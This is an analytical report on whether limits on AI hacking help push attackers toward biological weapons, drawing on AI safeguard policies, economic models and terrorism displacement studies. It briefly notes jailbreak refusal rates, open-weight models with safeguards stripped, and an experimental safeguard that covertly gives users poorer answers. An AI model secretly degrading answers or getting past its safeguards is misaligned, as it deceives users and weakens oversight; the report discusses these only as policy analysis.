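# Do limits on one AI capability push attackers toward biological weapons?

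## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Companies that build advanced AI systems restrict some of what those systems will do. A chatbot may decline to explain how to break into a computer network, or its developer may offer the most capable version only to customers whose identity and work it has checked. The most prominent new restrictions of 2026 concern hacking. The displacement claim holds that some people who lose access to one dangerous capability because of such restrictions will turn to another kind of attack, and that a few will turn to biological weapons. A successful biological attack could kill far more people than the attack they first had in mind.

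Suppose someone wants to cripple a hospital's computers and relies on an AI model to find the weak points. The developer tightens its safeguards, and the model stops helping with advanced hacking. The attacker then has roughly four options. They may give up, either by dropping the plan or by settling for whatever hacking they can manage alone. They may take the same request to a different AI model. They may attack by conventional means, with a bomb, a gun or a fire. Or they may switch to biology and try to obtain and release something that causes disease.

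Only the switch to biology would make the claim true. Someone might take several of these courses in turn, such as trying three other models before giving up. If a person rewords the request until the original model complies, the limit has failed and the person has not switched to anything.

### The terms

A capability limit, as this report uses the term, is any measure that makes an AI system less useful for one kind of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, uses the similar phrase "capability limitation" more narrowly, for changes to what a model knows or can do. It has sorted the measures against biological misuse by how they work. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters to catch suspicious questions and answers, and reserve some abilities for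 verified users. All of these measures can fail. Knowledge removed after training can be restored with modest effort, filters block legitimate scientists, and someone with a stolen identity can pass an identity check.

Displacement also depends on whether the user notices the limit. Someone who meets a refusal knows at once to look elsewhere. The Forum lists an experimental alternative in which the system covertly slows down or gives poorer answers, and a user who doesn't realise this is deliberate has less reason to leave. Monitoring is not by itself a capability limit. For example, since June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had Claude rate conversations for potential harm after it replies. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the ratings go to offline review and do not block anything.

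Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than with the other resources available to them, such as search engines, textbooks, knowledgeable friends and other AI models. If a rival model is nearly as good, limiting the system takes very little away from an attacker. A limit on hacking makes hacking a worse option, so biology looks better by comparison, but the limit does not make anyone better at biology.

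Displacement is a move by attackers to another target, method or tool because someone made the first one harder. The added difficulty must cause the move, so a person who had always meant to try a pathogen has not been displaced. Cross-domain displacement is a move from one kind of attack to another, such as from hacking to biological weapons. Model switching is a move from one AI system to another for the same purpose. A security measure can also have the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which it also reduces harms it did not target. For example, a would-be hacker discouraged by the measure might also abandon a planned bombing.

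Model switching is easiest where a capable open-weight model exists. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model produces its output. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and the developer can't supervise its use or recall it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a government-backed research review, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Some security researchers already complain that limits on closed models handicap defenders, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards stripped out, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. They may well be right, but their complaint is about model switching and isn't evidence that hackers take up biology.

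Estimating the size of the claimed effect requires the diversion share, which is the fraction of attempts stopped by a limit that are replaced by attempts at one other kind of attack. To use invented numbers, if a limit stops 1,000 serious hacking attempts and two of them are replaced by attempts at a biological attack, the diversion share from hacking to biology is 0.2%. A share that small would matter little if a biological attack did about as much damage as a hacking attack.

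### Why biology

Biological weapons are treated differently because some are contagious. Bombs and most chemical weapons do their damage once, to whoever is nearby. When the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, it killed 13 people and injured thousands. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that biosecurity specialists raised this case with the Financial Times. Unlike sarin, a pathogen that passes from person to person makes more of itself in everyone it infects, so the harm is not limited by how much the attackers could produce or afford. A small group could in principle start an outbreak that kills as many people as a war, so the harm from even a tiny diversion share might outweigh the hacking that a limit prevents.

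This argument covers only agents that spread. Anthrax does not normally pass between people, so an attack with it would look more like a chemical attack than an epidemic. Computer worms also copy themselves, but they mostly damage computers, and any deaths that result are indirect. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much AI adds to the biological danger, though he also thought that they and policymakers were unprepared.

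According to the same report, AI executives and biosecurity specialists increasingly think that biology will be the next area to protect after cybersecurity. They expect models to get better at biology, which could happen whether or not anyone restricts hacking. The displacement claim is instead about how attackers respond when one capability is restricted.

### Which domains are restricted in late 2026

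Developers and the US government have added more new restrictions on hacking this year than on any other AI capability. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating from the company. Critical is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The evidence was fairly direct, since in expert-led tests Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

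OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit access to its advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by customers of Daybreak Blue, the company's access tier for cybersecurity defenders. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but did not name the organisations. Astra is meant to refuse everyone else who asks for this kind of help. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, before any separate filter could act.

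The boundary has since moved. On 5 November OpenAI announced a specialised model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Firms must pass a review of their intended uses and security practices to get access, and individual researchers need an invitation, identity checks and a legal attestation, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI also told individual members of Daybreak Blue that from 20 November they would lose access through the programming interface that lets outside software call the model. Requests sent that way would again be subject to the ordinary cyber refusals, though individuals could still use the service through OpenAI's coding tool, as Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported. Institutions have gained access more easily. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity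 agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models.

The US government's main new measure on advanced models this year also concerns hacking. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which instructs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence, and it does not mention biology. It is not strictly a capability limit, because it takes nothing away from any user, but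 it could become the basis for one.

It is hard to tell from outside how the framework works in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised it in August without publishing it. It was still not public on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reviewed what outsiders did not know about it. The government had also acted more forcefully than the order's voluntary language suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models, which the government brought about through an export control order, and a two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6. The displacement claim fits such a shutdown poorly, because a shutdown removes a model's help with both biology and hacking and so gives nobody a reason to prefer biology.

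At least one federal initiative of 2026 covers more than hacking. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that describes internal controls covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Developers set limits on biology earlier than on cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models during 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February 2026. All three companies also vet users for access to advanced capabilities. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists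 whose use of Claude, the company said, could support biological weapons development.

GPT-6 Cyber has a Critical rating for cybersecurity and the lower rating of High for biology and chemistry. The two ratings are based on very different kinds of evidence, so the lower one doesn't mean that biology is less dangerous or less guarded. A tester can have a model attack a browser and see whether it breaks in. Nobody can run the equivalent test in biology because, as Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand told the Financial Times, "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Developers have therefore restricted biology largely as a precaution, because they could not rule out the risk.

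Precaution has a serious drawback here because so much of the work is dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause harm. For example, the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, to reduce the number of harmless requests blocked by mistake, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. The Financial Times later reported that Fable hands "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers safer for them. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the newspaper was describing the rule as it stood before August. Either way, the loosening did not extend to virology, the field that matters most for an agent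 that spreads.

Developers give conventional violence less specialised treatment. Their policies prohibit using their tools for terrorism, but University of Cambridge researchers found in July that Boko Haram militants had used several of the tools.

After being refused help with hacking, the hospital attacker from the example would face another set of safeguards when asking the same model for help with a dangerous virus. In OpenAI's case, those safeguards are older than the ones for hacking. To get AI help with a biological attack, this person would probably have to switch models as well as plans. But if an open-weight model with its safeguards removed will help with a virus, it will very likely help with hacking too, and the attacker then has much less reason to change plans. The claim is stronger for attackers for whom the substitute model is too weak at hacking to be worth using, or who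 would attempt biology without much help from AI.

Displacement could also move attackers away from biology. Someone who was refused help obtaining a pathogen might settle for explosives or hacking. That would be cross-domain displacement too, and it would usually be an improvement if the aim is to prevent mass deaths.

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have measured movement in either direction after a limit was placed on an AI system. Such a study would have to track what people did after a model refused them, but a developer ordinarily sees only what happens on its own service.

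## How an attacker chooses between one kind of attack and another

Economists tend to model attackers the way they model anyone else facing a risky choice. For each option, the attacker weighs the chance of success, the value of success and the cost of trying, where cost covers money and time as well as the danger of arrest or death. The expected payoff is

U = p × V − c

with p for the chance of success, V for its value to the attacker and c for the cost. The attacker picks the option with the highest U. Doing nothing counts as an option with a payoff of zero, so nobody attempts an attack that comes out below zero.

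A capability limit makes one option worse for an attacker. If an AI model stops helping with hacking, a break-in is less likely to work, or the attacker has to spend months learning the skill or pay someone who already has it. Either way, a successful hack takes more time or money on average, while the payoffs of the other options stay the same.

A limit on AI hacking capability may do little to push an attacker toward biology, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose hacking has a 50% chance of a success worth 100 and requires resources worth 20, for an expected payoff of 30. A bombing has a 20% chance of a success worth 100 and requires 15, for a payoff of 5. A biological attack has a 1% chance of a success worth 1,000 and requires 50, for a payoff of −40. If a limit cuts the chance of a successful hack to 10%, the payoff from hacking drops to −10 and the attacker turns to bombing.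 Biology compares better with hacking than it did before, but its payoff is still −40, the lowest of the three.

The limit would push this person into biology only if they valued a successful biological attack at between 5,500 and 8,000. At a lower value they would choose the bomb, and at a higher one they would already have chosen biology while the AI was still helping with hacking. Attackers who lose their favourite option move to their second choice, so displacement toward biology depends on how many hackers rank biology second.

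### Substitutes, complements and the diversion share

Two kinds of attack are substitutes if making one harder leads to more of the other, and complements if it leads to less. Bombs and guns are probably substitutes for someone who wants to kill people at a public event. Ransomware and bombs are complements for a group that pays for its bombs with ransoms. A limit on hacking would then prevent some bombings too, which is one way to get a diffusion of benefits. The same two weapons can be substitutes for one group and complements for another, depending on what each group wants them for.

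The displacement claim is true only if at least some people treat hacking and biological attacks as substitutes. The diversion share, the fraction of stopped hacking attempts that biological attempts replace, measures how closely the two substitute for each other. Competition authorities make a similar estimate when two companies want to merge, calculating what fraction of the customers who leave one brand after a price rise would switch to the other. They can use sales records and surveys to do this, but nobody has comparable data on attackers.

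The diversion share excludes people who take their hacking request to another AI model and carry on, because the limit hasn't stopped them. If half of all hackers switch models successfully, the limit stops half as many attempts and half as many people turn to biology, but the share can stay the same. The share includes both failed and successful attempts.

### A worked example with 1,000 people

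In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people have some interest in causing harm or profiting from it. While AI help with hacking is available, 600 of them would choose hacking, 99 would choose conventional violence, 1 would choose a biological attack and 300 would do nothing. A limit then removes hacking as an option for all of them, and no other model offers a way around it.

The simplest assumption is that the 600 spread over the remaining options in the same proportions as the other 400 people. One of those 400 chose biology, so biology gains 600 ÷ 400 = 1.5 people and rises from 1 to 2.5. The diversion share is 1.5 ÷ 600, or 0.25%. The same assumption raises conventional violence from 99 people to 247.5. That is a reason to doubt it, because it implies that about a quarter of all hackers would take up violence if they could no longer hack.

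Economists' standard objection to this proportional rule is that it ignores how much more alike some options are than others. Suppose half the commuters in a town drive, a quarter take red buses and a quarter take blue buses. If the red buses stop running, the rule predicts that two thirds of their passengers will start driving, when nearly all of them would take a blue bus.

Accounting for motives lowers the estimate. Suppose that 590 of the 600 hackers want only money. Bombs and pathogens won't earn them any, so they give up or turn to some other non-violent crime, which counts as "nothing" here. The remaining 10 belong to a violent group of 200 people, in which 99 had chosen conventional violence, 1 biology and 90 nothing. If those 10 spread in proportion to the choices of the other 190, biology gains 10 ÷ 190, or about 0.05 people, which means one extra person in about twenty populations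 of this size. The diversion share is now about 0.009%, roughly a thirtieth of the first estimate.

The gain is proportional to the number of violent hackers. With 100 of them instead of 10, and nobody else's choices changed, biology would gain about half a person.

The limit could apply to AI help with chemical weapons instead of hacking. The 99 people under "conventional violence" have so far included everyone who would attack physically without using biology. Suppose 8 of them had chosen chemical weapons, and 4 of those 8 insist on an unconventional weapon. Those 4 turn to biology because nuclear and radiological weapons are out of their reach. The other 4 spread over the violent group's remaining choices, which adds about 0.02 more to biology. Biology rises from 1 to about 5, and the diversion share from chemical weapons to biology is about 50%.

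| Number of people choosing | Before any limit | Hacking removed, proportional spread | Hacking removed, motives included | Chemical help limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600.2 |
| Conventional violence (including chemical) | 99 | 247.5 | 104.2 | 92.9 |
| Biology | 1 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 5.02 |
| Nothing | 300 | 750 | 894.7 | 301.9 |
| Diversion share to biology | – | 0.25% | 0.009% | 50% |

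When the calculation includes motives, stopping 600 hackers adds 0.05 biological attackers, and stopping 8 chemical attackers adds four. The whole difference comes from the attackers' motives and how similar their original kind of attack is to a biological one. A limit on a very popular capability may push almost nobody toward biology if most of its users are thieves, while a limit on a rarely used capability can matter a lot if its users see biology as the next best option.

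The 50% follows from the example's assumption that 4 people insist on an unconventional weapon. The example also doesn't show that chemical safeguards are a mistake. The model would probably refuse to help those 4 people with biology too, because developers tend to restrict the two fields together. And counting attempts isn't enough to judge whether a limit is worth having, which depends on how the harm it prevents compares with the harm it adds.

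### When experts guess what terrorists will do

To assess the risk of biological attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security got many numbers like these by asking experts. Its 2006 Biological Threat Risk Assessment was a computer model of the deliberate release of any of 28 biological agents. It represented an attack as an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step and has a probability on every branch. Engineers developed event trees for reactor accidents and other failures that don't involve anyone's choices, but the department's tree also included terrorists' decisions. Experts estimated how likely each decision was, and the model then treated it as a chance event.

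The National Research Council advises the US government on scientific questions. Its report *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) objected that the department's model did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who respond to what defenders do. In the model, the probability that terrorists would make a given decision did not depend on the consequences of the attack. The council wanted the probability of each choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also found mathematical errors and advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults.

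This criticism applies to displacement. Suppose the government stockpiles a vaccine against one agent. A sensible attacker would consider using a different one, but the model can't reflect that change if experts have already fixed the probability that the other agent is used. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it counts the hacking attempts that a limit prevents but treats biological risk as constant, because it then assumes without checking that the diversion share is zero.

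The Council proposed three alternatives. The least disruptive was to keep the tree but have the terrorist take, at every decision point, whichever branch leads to the most expected damage. Another was a game-theoretic model that also allowed for the variability of outcomes. The third was an optimisation in three steps, in which the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees those investments and picks an attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. In symbols, the defender is solving

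min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

where d is the defence strategy, a the attack and m the response afterwards. The attacker can see d because investments on this scale are too big to hide. A chatbot's refusal is visible in much the same way, at least to the person who receives it. If the defender strengthens one defence, the most damaging attack that remains may be a different one, so displacement comes out of the calculation.

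However, the three-step model assumes that attackers want to maximise exactly what the defender wants to minimise. The National Research Council thought this fitted al-Qaeda, citing a captured training manual, but conceded that other terrorists may have different priorities. It called the approach very conservative because it prepares the defender for the worst possible attack. The approach is reasonable for deciding which vaccines to buy, but it would probably give far too high an estimate of a diversion share. It treats every attacker, including the 590 hackers who only wanted money, as someone looking for the most damaging option left.

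### A game between terrorists and a government

Mohtadi and Weber (2019) built a model of the kind the Council had in mind in *Terrorism risk and optimal policy response*. The model is a game, which in economics means a situation where each side's best move depends on what the other side does. Terrorists can use conventional methods, such as suicide attacks, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The government decides how much to spend on counterterrorism. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of plans where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

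Mohtadi and Weber calibrated the game by setting its parameters to match real data on terrorism. They first estimated the distribution of attack severity, which is heavy-tailed, so very large attacks are rare but much less rare than they would be under a bell curve. From this they worked out the chance that an attack succeeds, the effort needed to launch one and the intrinsic difficulty of each type. Effort and difficulty, which an outsider can't observe directly, correspond roughly to the cost term in the simple choice model.

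In equilibrium, CBRN attacks are less likely than conventional ones and harder to carry out, but deadlier. They are deadly enough that the government's best policy is to weight its spending toward defence against them. The worry that limits on one AI capability push attackers toward biological weapons rests on the same reasoning.

The game is weak evidence that terrorists switch weapons, however. Mohtadi and Weber assumed that terrorists can substitute one type of weapon for the other, so the results can't independently confirm it. The CBRN category is also very broad. Chemical weapons account for most of its serious incidents, so calibrating the game on the whole category provides little evidence about pathogens that spread from person to person. The game doesn't include AI or people who hack for money.

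In a companion paper, *Catastrophe and Rational Policy*, Mohtadi and Weber (2021) compared mathematical curves for the severity of attacks. Where a Weibull distribution was the best predictor, they found US counterterrorism policy to be rational and in fact optimal. In other cases, the better predictor was a generalised Pareto distribution with no finite mean. This happens when the distribution's shape parameter, which governs how slowly extreme events become rarer, is 1 or more. The average severity then never settles as the data accumulate, because sooner or later one attack outweighs all the earlier ones together. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't be done without an average, so they had to offer "work-arounds" for these cases.

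The choice of curve could decide the whole argument about displacement. A curve extended far beyond the data can imply that the average harm of a biological attack is infinite, in which case any diversion share above zero, including the 0.009% in the worked example, would outweigh all the hacking a limit could prevent. The real average is finite, because an attack can't kill more people than there are. Where the analyst cuts the curve off may therefore affect the answer more than anything known about attackers.

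### How well real attackers fit the model

*In the Opponent's Shoes* (Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, 2015) compared the assumptions behind such models with research on terrorists and on human judgement in general. It concludes that terrorists are neither fully rational nor irrational. The models are fairly accurate on their central point, since terrorists do respond to incentives. They tend to use riskier tactics only when those are more effective, and they have quickly switched to other targets when security improved at the first. Studies of metal detectors at airports are a well-known test of this. According to the paper, tighter security against one type of attack makes that type less attractive and the others more attractive.

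The paper also proposes a simple rule, that terrorists will prefer one attack to another if it is more effective and no riskier. This seems right, but it doesn't help in comparing a bomb with a pathogen, because the rule doesn't cover trade-offs. A pathogen could do far more damage but is also far more likely to fail. The paper says its evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers seldom get access to terrorists.

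#### Limited information

The simple model assumes that attackers know their chances of success. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller found no direct evidence on how well terrorists estimate these chances, but think terrorists probably share common human biases such as overconfidence. Anger makes people more optimistic and more willing to take risks, while fear does the reverse. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller suggest that analysts should expect anger to dominate while a group plans an attack and fear to matter more when its members carry it out.

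A modest error about the chance of success can change an attacker's choice. In the first set of invented numbers, biology had a 1% chance of success and a payoff of −40. If the attacker wrongly believes the chance is 6%, the payoff appears to be 10, which is lower than hacking (30) but higher than the bomb (5). The attacker therefore starts with hacking and switches to biology once the limit is in place. The real chance of success is still 1%, so this kind of overconfidence adds many more attempts than successful attacks.

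Impatience probably makes biological weapons less attractive. Strong emotion leads people to favour immediate rewards over distant ones, and Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller suggest that models of some terrorists' decisions should discount the future heavily. A weapon that takes months of uncertain laboratory work would appeal less to these terrorists than one they can use next week. But some groups are known for patient long-term planning, so this can't apply to everyone.

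#### Group preferences

Most models, including the one in *In the Opponent's Shoes*, treat an organisation as one person with one set of goals. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller acknowledge this simplification, and much of the research they review suggests that the goals are not purely political. The political scientist Max Abrahms argues that terrorist organisations do more to preserve their own solidarity than to achieve their stated aims. In one study they cite, members were ten times more likely to have joined for social bonds than for ideology. Some groups reject peace deals that would give them much of what they say they want, apparently because peace would end the group.

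If Abrahms is right, many groups have reasons to stay with familiar attacks. A bombing gives members something to do together, and a biological attack could bring reprisals that destroy the organisation. But groups that operate across borders compete for news coverage, and the economists Kate Ivanova and Todd Sandler have argued that this leads them to seek more ghastly attacks. A group may also want more from an attack than deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, yet they caused panic across the United States, disrupted the mail and cost around $1 billion.

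#### Habit and ease of access

Past behaviour may matter more than any of this. Tishler (2013), in *C, B, R, or N*, reports an earlier finding by Ivanova and Sandler that past CBRN incidents raised the likelihood of future ones more than any other factor they examined. Part of their explanation was that a group acquires the skills, equipment and contacts once, which makes later attacks easier. This pattern fits the rational model if the cost term differs from person to person. Someone who has spent years learning to hack would have to start almost from scratch in biology, which should keep the diversion share from hacking low. People already working on chemical weapons may find the switch easier.

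Tishler also tested whether terrorists choose whichever unconventional weapon is easiest to get. The analysis related the type of weapon in 1,431 incidents in 90 countries between 1990 and 2011 to the size of the relevant industries in each country and the state's capacity to regulate them. Across the whole sample, the ratio of chemical to biological incidents was higher where the chemical industry was larger relative to the pharmaceutical industry. But over half the incidents were hoaxes or pranks, and 94% of those were biological, compared with 13% of the serious attacks. Among the serious attacks alone, neither industry size nor the state's capacity to regulate had a significant effect on the choice of weapon.

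Tishler concludes that people planning a serious attack go after the weapon they want, whether or not it is easy to obtain. That would count against the simple model, in which a change in how hard a weapon is to obtain should matter, and it would suggest that limits push few people from one unconventional weapon to another. The evidence is too weak to settle this. The test on serious attacks used only 414 incidents, and a country's pharmaceutical exports are a poor guide to what one person there can obtain. The data also cover only attackers and hoaxers who had already chosen an unconventional weapon, so they can't be used to estimate how many hackers or bombers would turn to one.

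A further problem is that Tishler used a multinomial logit, a standard regression for choices among several options, whose basic form assumes the proportional rule. If one weapon becomes unavailable, the model predicts that the attackers who would have used it will divide among the remaining weapons in the same proportions as other attackers with the same measured characteristics. In the worked example, almost none of the 8 chemical attackers would switch to biology under that rule, even though 4 of them would accept no other substitute.

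## What happened when earlier security measures closed off one kind of attack

On 5 January 1973 US airlines began searching all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons, and airports in other countries soon installed metal detectors too. The searches made hijacking much harder from a known date and did nothing to protect other targets. A limit on a single AI capability would similarly make one kind of attack harder without protecting against others, so the years after 1973 are a good place to look for evidence that attackers switch methods or targets.

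### Metal detectors and hijacking

Hijackings of US aircraft fell steeply after airlines introduced the searches. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted 124 hijackings between 1968 and 1972, including failed attempts, but only 11 between 1973 and the third quarter of 1976. He fitted a statistical model to data from before 1973 and used it to estimate how many hijackings there would have been in the later period without the searches, assuming that the authorities' success in catching hijackers stayed at its 1972 level. He estimated that there would have been between 41 and 60 more, although his conclusion puts the top of the range at 67.

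Hijacking might also have been a fad that was about to pass anyway. Landes tested this using the number of foreign hijackings as a measure of the fad. He calculated that with half as many foreign hijackings between 1968 and 1972, the United States would have had 19 to 23 fewer hijackings. If the authorities had caught 80% of hijackers throughout those years, instead of an average of 45%, there would have been 68 to 78 fewer. The fad therefore seems to explain only a small part of the pattern. But Landes counted only hijackings, so his results can't show what would-be hijackers did instead.

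Enders and Sandler (1993) studied that question in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 on transnational terrorism (attacks that involve more than one country), sorted by type of attack. Their main tool was a vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, because a wave of kidnappings in one quarter may affect hijackings in the next. They combined it with intervention analysis, which estimates how much each type of attack rose or fell once a policy began, after allowing for its usual fluctuations.

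Hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell after airports installed metal detectors. But kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, increased. Economists would call the attacks that increased substitutes for hijacking, and the attacks on diplomats complements. The fall in attacks on diplomats looks like a diffusion of benefits, since airport metal detectors do not protect embassies.

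*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve planes, and 7 more assassinations. Hijackings worldwide had averaged just over 16 per quarter before 1973. Sandler also cites an earlier estimate of almost 11 fewer hijackings per quarter.

The increases add up to 19 attacks, more than the 14 hijackings that disappeared. This doesn't show that each prevented hijacking led to more than one other attack, because the sum leaves out the detectors' reduction in threats and attacks on diplomats. Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article from Enders's university, describes the substitution as one-for-one, with no change in the total number of incidents, which is more exact than the published estimates can support.

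#### Fortified embassies

In October 1976 the United States fortified its embassies and missions. According to Sandler, attacks on US diplomatic targets then fell from about eight per quarter to just over three. Enders and Sandler found that the fortifications reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. Attackers who could no longer get into a compound killed diplomats and military personnel outside it. Sandler considers these assassinations more harmful to society than the attacks the fortifications prevented.

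This part of the terrorism evidence most resembles the worry about biological weapons, because a measure that reduced the number of attacks of one kind may have made the remaining ones worse. But the attackers changed their method only slightly. They still targeted American officials with guns and bombs, and only had to wait for them somewhere else.

### A review that found no clear overall effect

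*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, found more than 20,000 studies on terrorism. Only seven of them evaluated a counter-terrorism measure with at least a moderately rigorous method.

In the pooled studies of airport security, hijackings fell by an average of 6.25 per time period (three months in most of the studies), while attacks of other kinds rose by 6.75. Both changes were statistically significant. Averaging all the airport findings, for hijackings and other attacks together, gave a fall of 0.96, which was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.91 to a rise of 0.998).

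The 0.96 figure is an average across findings, not a total across attacks, so it does not prove that terrorists replaced every hijacking with something else. A study that reported separate results for kidnappings, assassinations and bombings entered the average several times, and different studies often counted the same attacks. Lum and colleagues warn that they pooled the results for illustration only. The average is also not statistically significant, so it is consistent with a moderate fall in terrorism or a small rise.

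The findings are also not independent. Fifteen of the 16 airport estimates the review lists come from studies by Enders, Sandler or their collaborator Jon Cauley. Those studies mostly drew on one family of chronologies compiled from news reports. If journalists began to report kidnappings more thoroughly in the mid-1970s, the estimates that count kidnappings would all overstate the increase in the same way.

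The pooled result for protecting embassies and diplomats was a fall of 0.45, again not significant, and Lum and colleagues saw no evidence that these measures worked. This may still be consistent with the fall from eight attacks to three, because their average also includes hijackings, threats and bombings, so it could hide a real fall in attacks on embassies.

### Why studies of the same measure disagree

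Whether metal detectors at airports pushed hijackers toward other attacks depends largely on who the hijackers were. In 1969, 96% of the people who hijacked US planes were trying to reach Cuba, according to Landes, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. By 1972 the figure was 25%, and a new group was demanding ransom money and a parachute. Eighteen people tried this and one got away. About a quarter of captured hijackers went to mental institutions. Few of these people would have switched to assassination because of metal detectors.

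In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) found that policy measures significantly affected the likelihood of non-terrorist hijackings but not of terrorist ones. If they are right, many of the people who stopped hijacking planes were not the people who carried out the extra kidnappings. Some of the apparent displacement in the quarterly totals would then be two unrelated trends that crossed in 1973. The totals can't settle this because they count attacks and don't track what each attacker did next.

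The effect of the searches is also hard to separate from that of a treaty the United States and Cuba signed on 15 February 1973, which required each country to extradite or punish hijackers. The searches had begun only six weeks earlier, and quarterly data put both measures in the same period. Landes attributed about 55% of the prevented hijackings to the searches' effect before boarding, and the rest to a higher chance of capture once a hijacking was under way. Both measures raised that chance, the searches because they gave crews more reason to think that a hijacker was unarmed.

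Whether total terrorism fell after the detectors arrived in 1973 depends on which years are compared. US State Department figures that Sandler reproduces show transnational terrorist attacks falling by more than a third, from 558 in 1972 to 345 in 1973. But 1972 was an unusually bad year, and the average rose from about 290 attacks a year for 1968 to 1972 to about 399 for 1973 to 1977. Enders and Sandler's method handles this better than either comparison, but it still has to separate the effect of the detectors from everything else that changed in the early 1970s.

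A better approach is to follow the groups that the metal detectors obstructed. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, used the Global Terrorism Database to study only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. They looked for displacement and diffusion of benefits in the groups' methods, targets and weapons, and found a "complex set" of both. This design comes closest to testing the displacement claim because it excludes people who hijacked planes only to get to Cuba. The mixed result suggests that some displacement occurred, but that groups did not simply switch to whatever attack was still available.

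A later case offers clearer evidence against displacement. The United States greatly increased security at home after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which might have pushed terrorists toward American targets abroad. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, examined attacks from 1994 to 2013 and found that they fell significantly both at home and abroad. They argue that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are busy with conflicts in their own countries, and that only a handful have ever operated far from home. They regard their results as a convincing rejection of displacement.

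That conclusion seems too strong. The United States was also attacking al-Qaeda directly, and the group lost training camps, safe havens and senior planners. An organisation with fewer people and less money will carry out fewer attacks everywhere, which could hide some shift from protected targets to unprotected ones.

### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have many more cases to work with. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier to commit, for instance through better locks or lighting. Most of the evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement or in several places, for a total of 574 checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, and diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond what the measure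 targeted, appeared in 27%.

*The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, groups 572 of these checks for displacement by what the offenders might have changed.

| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
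| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
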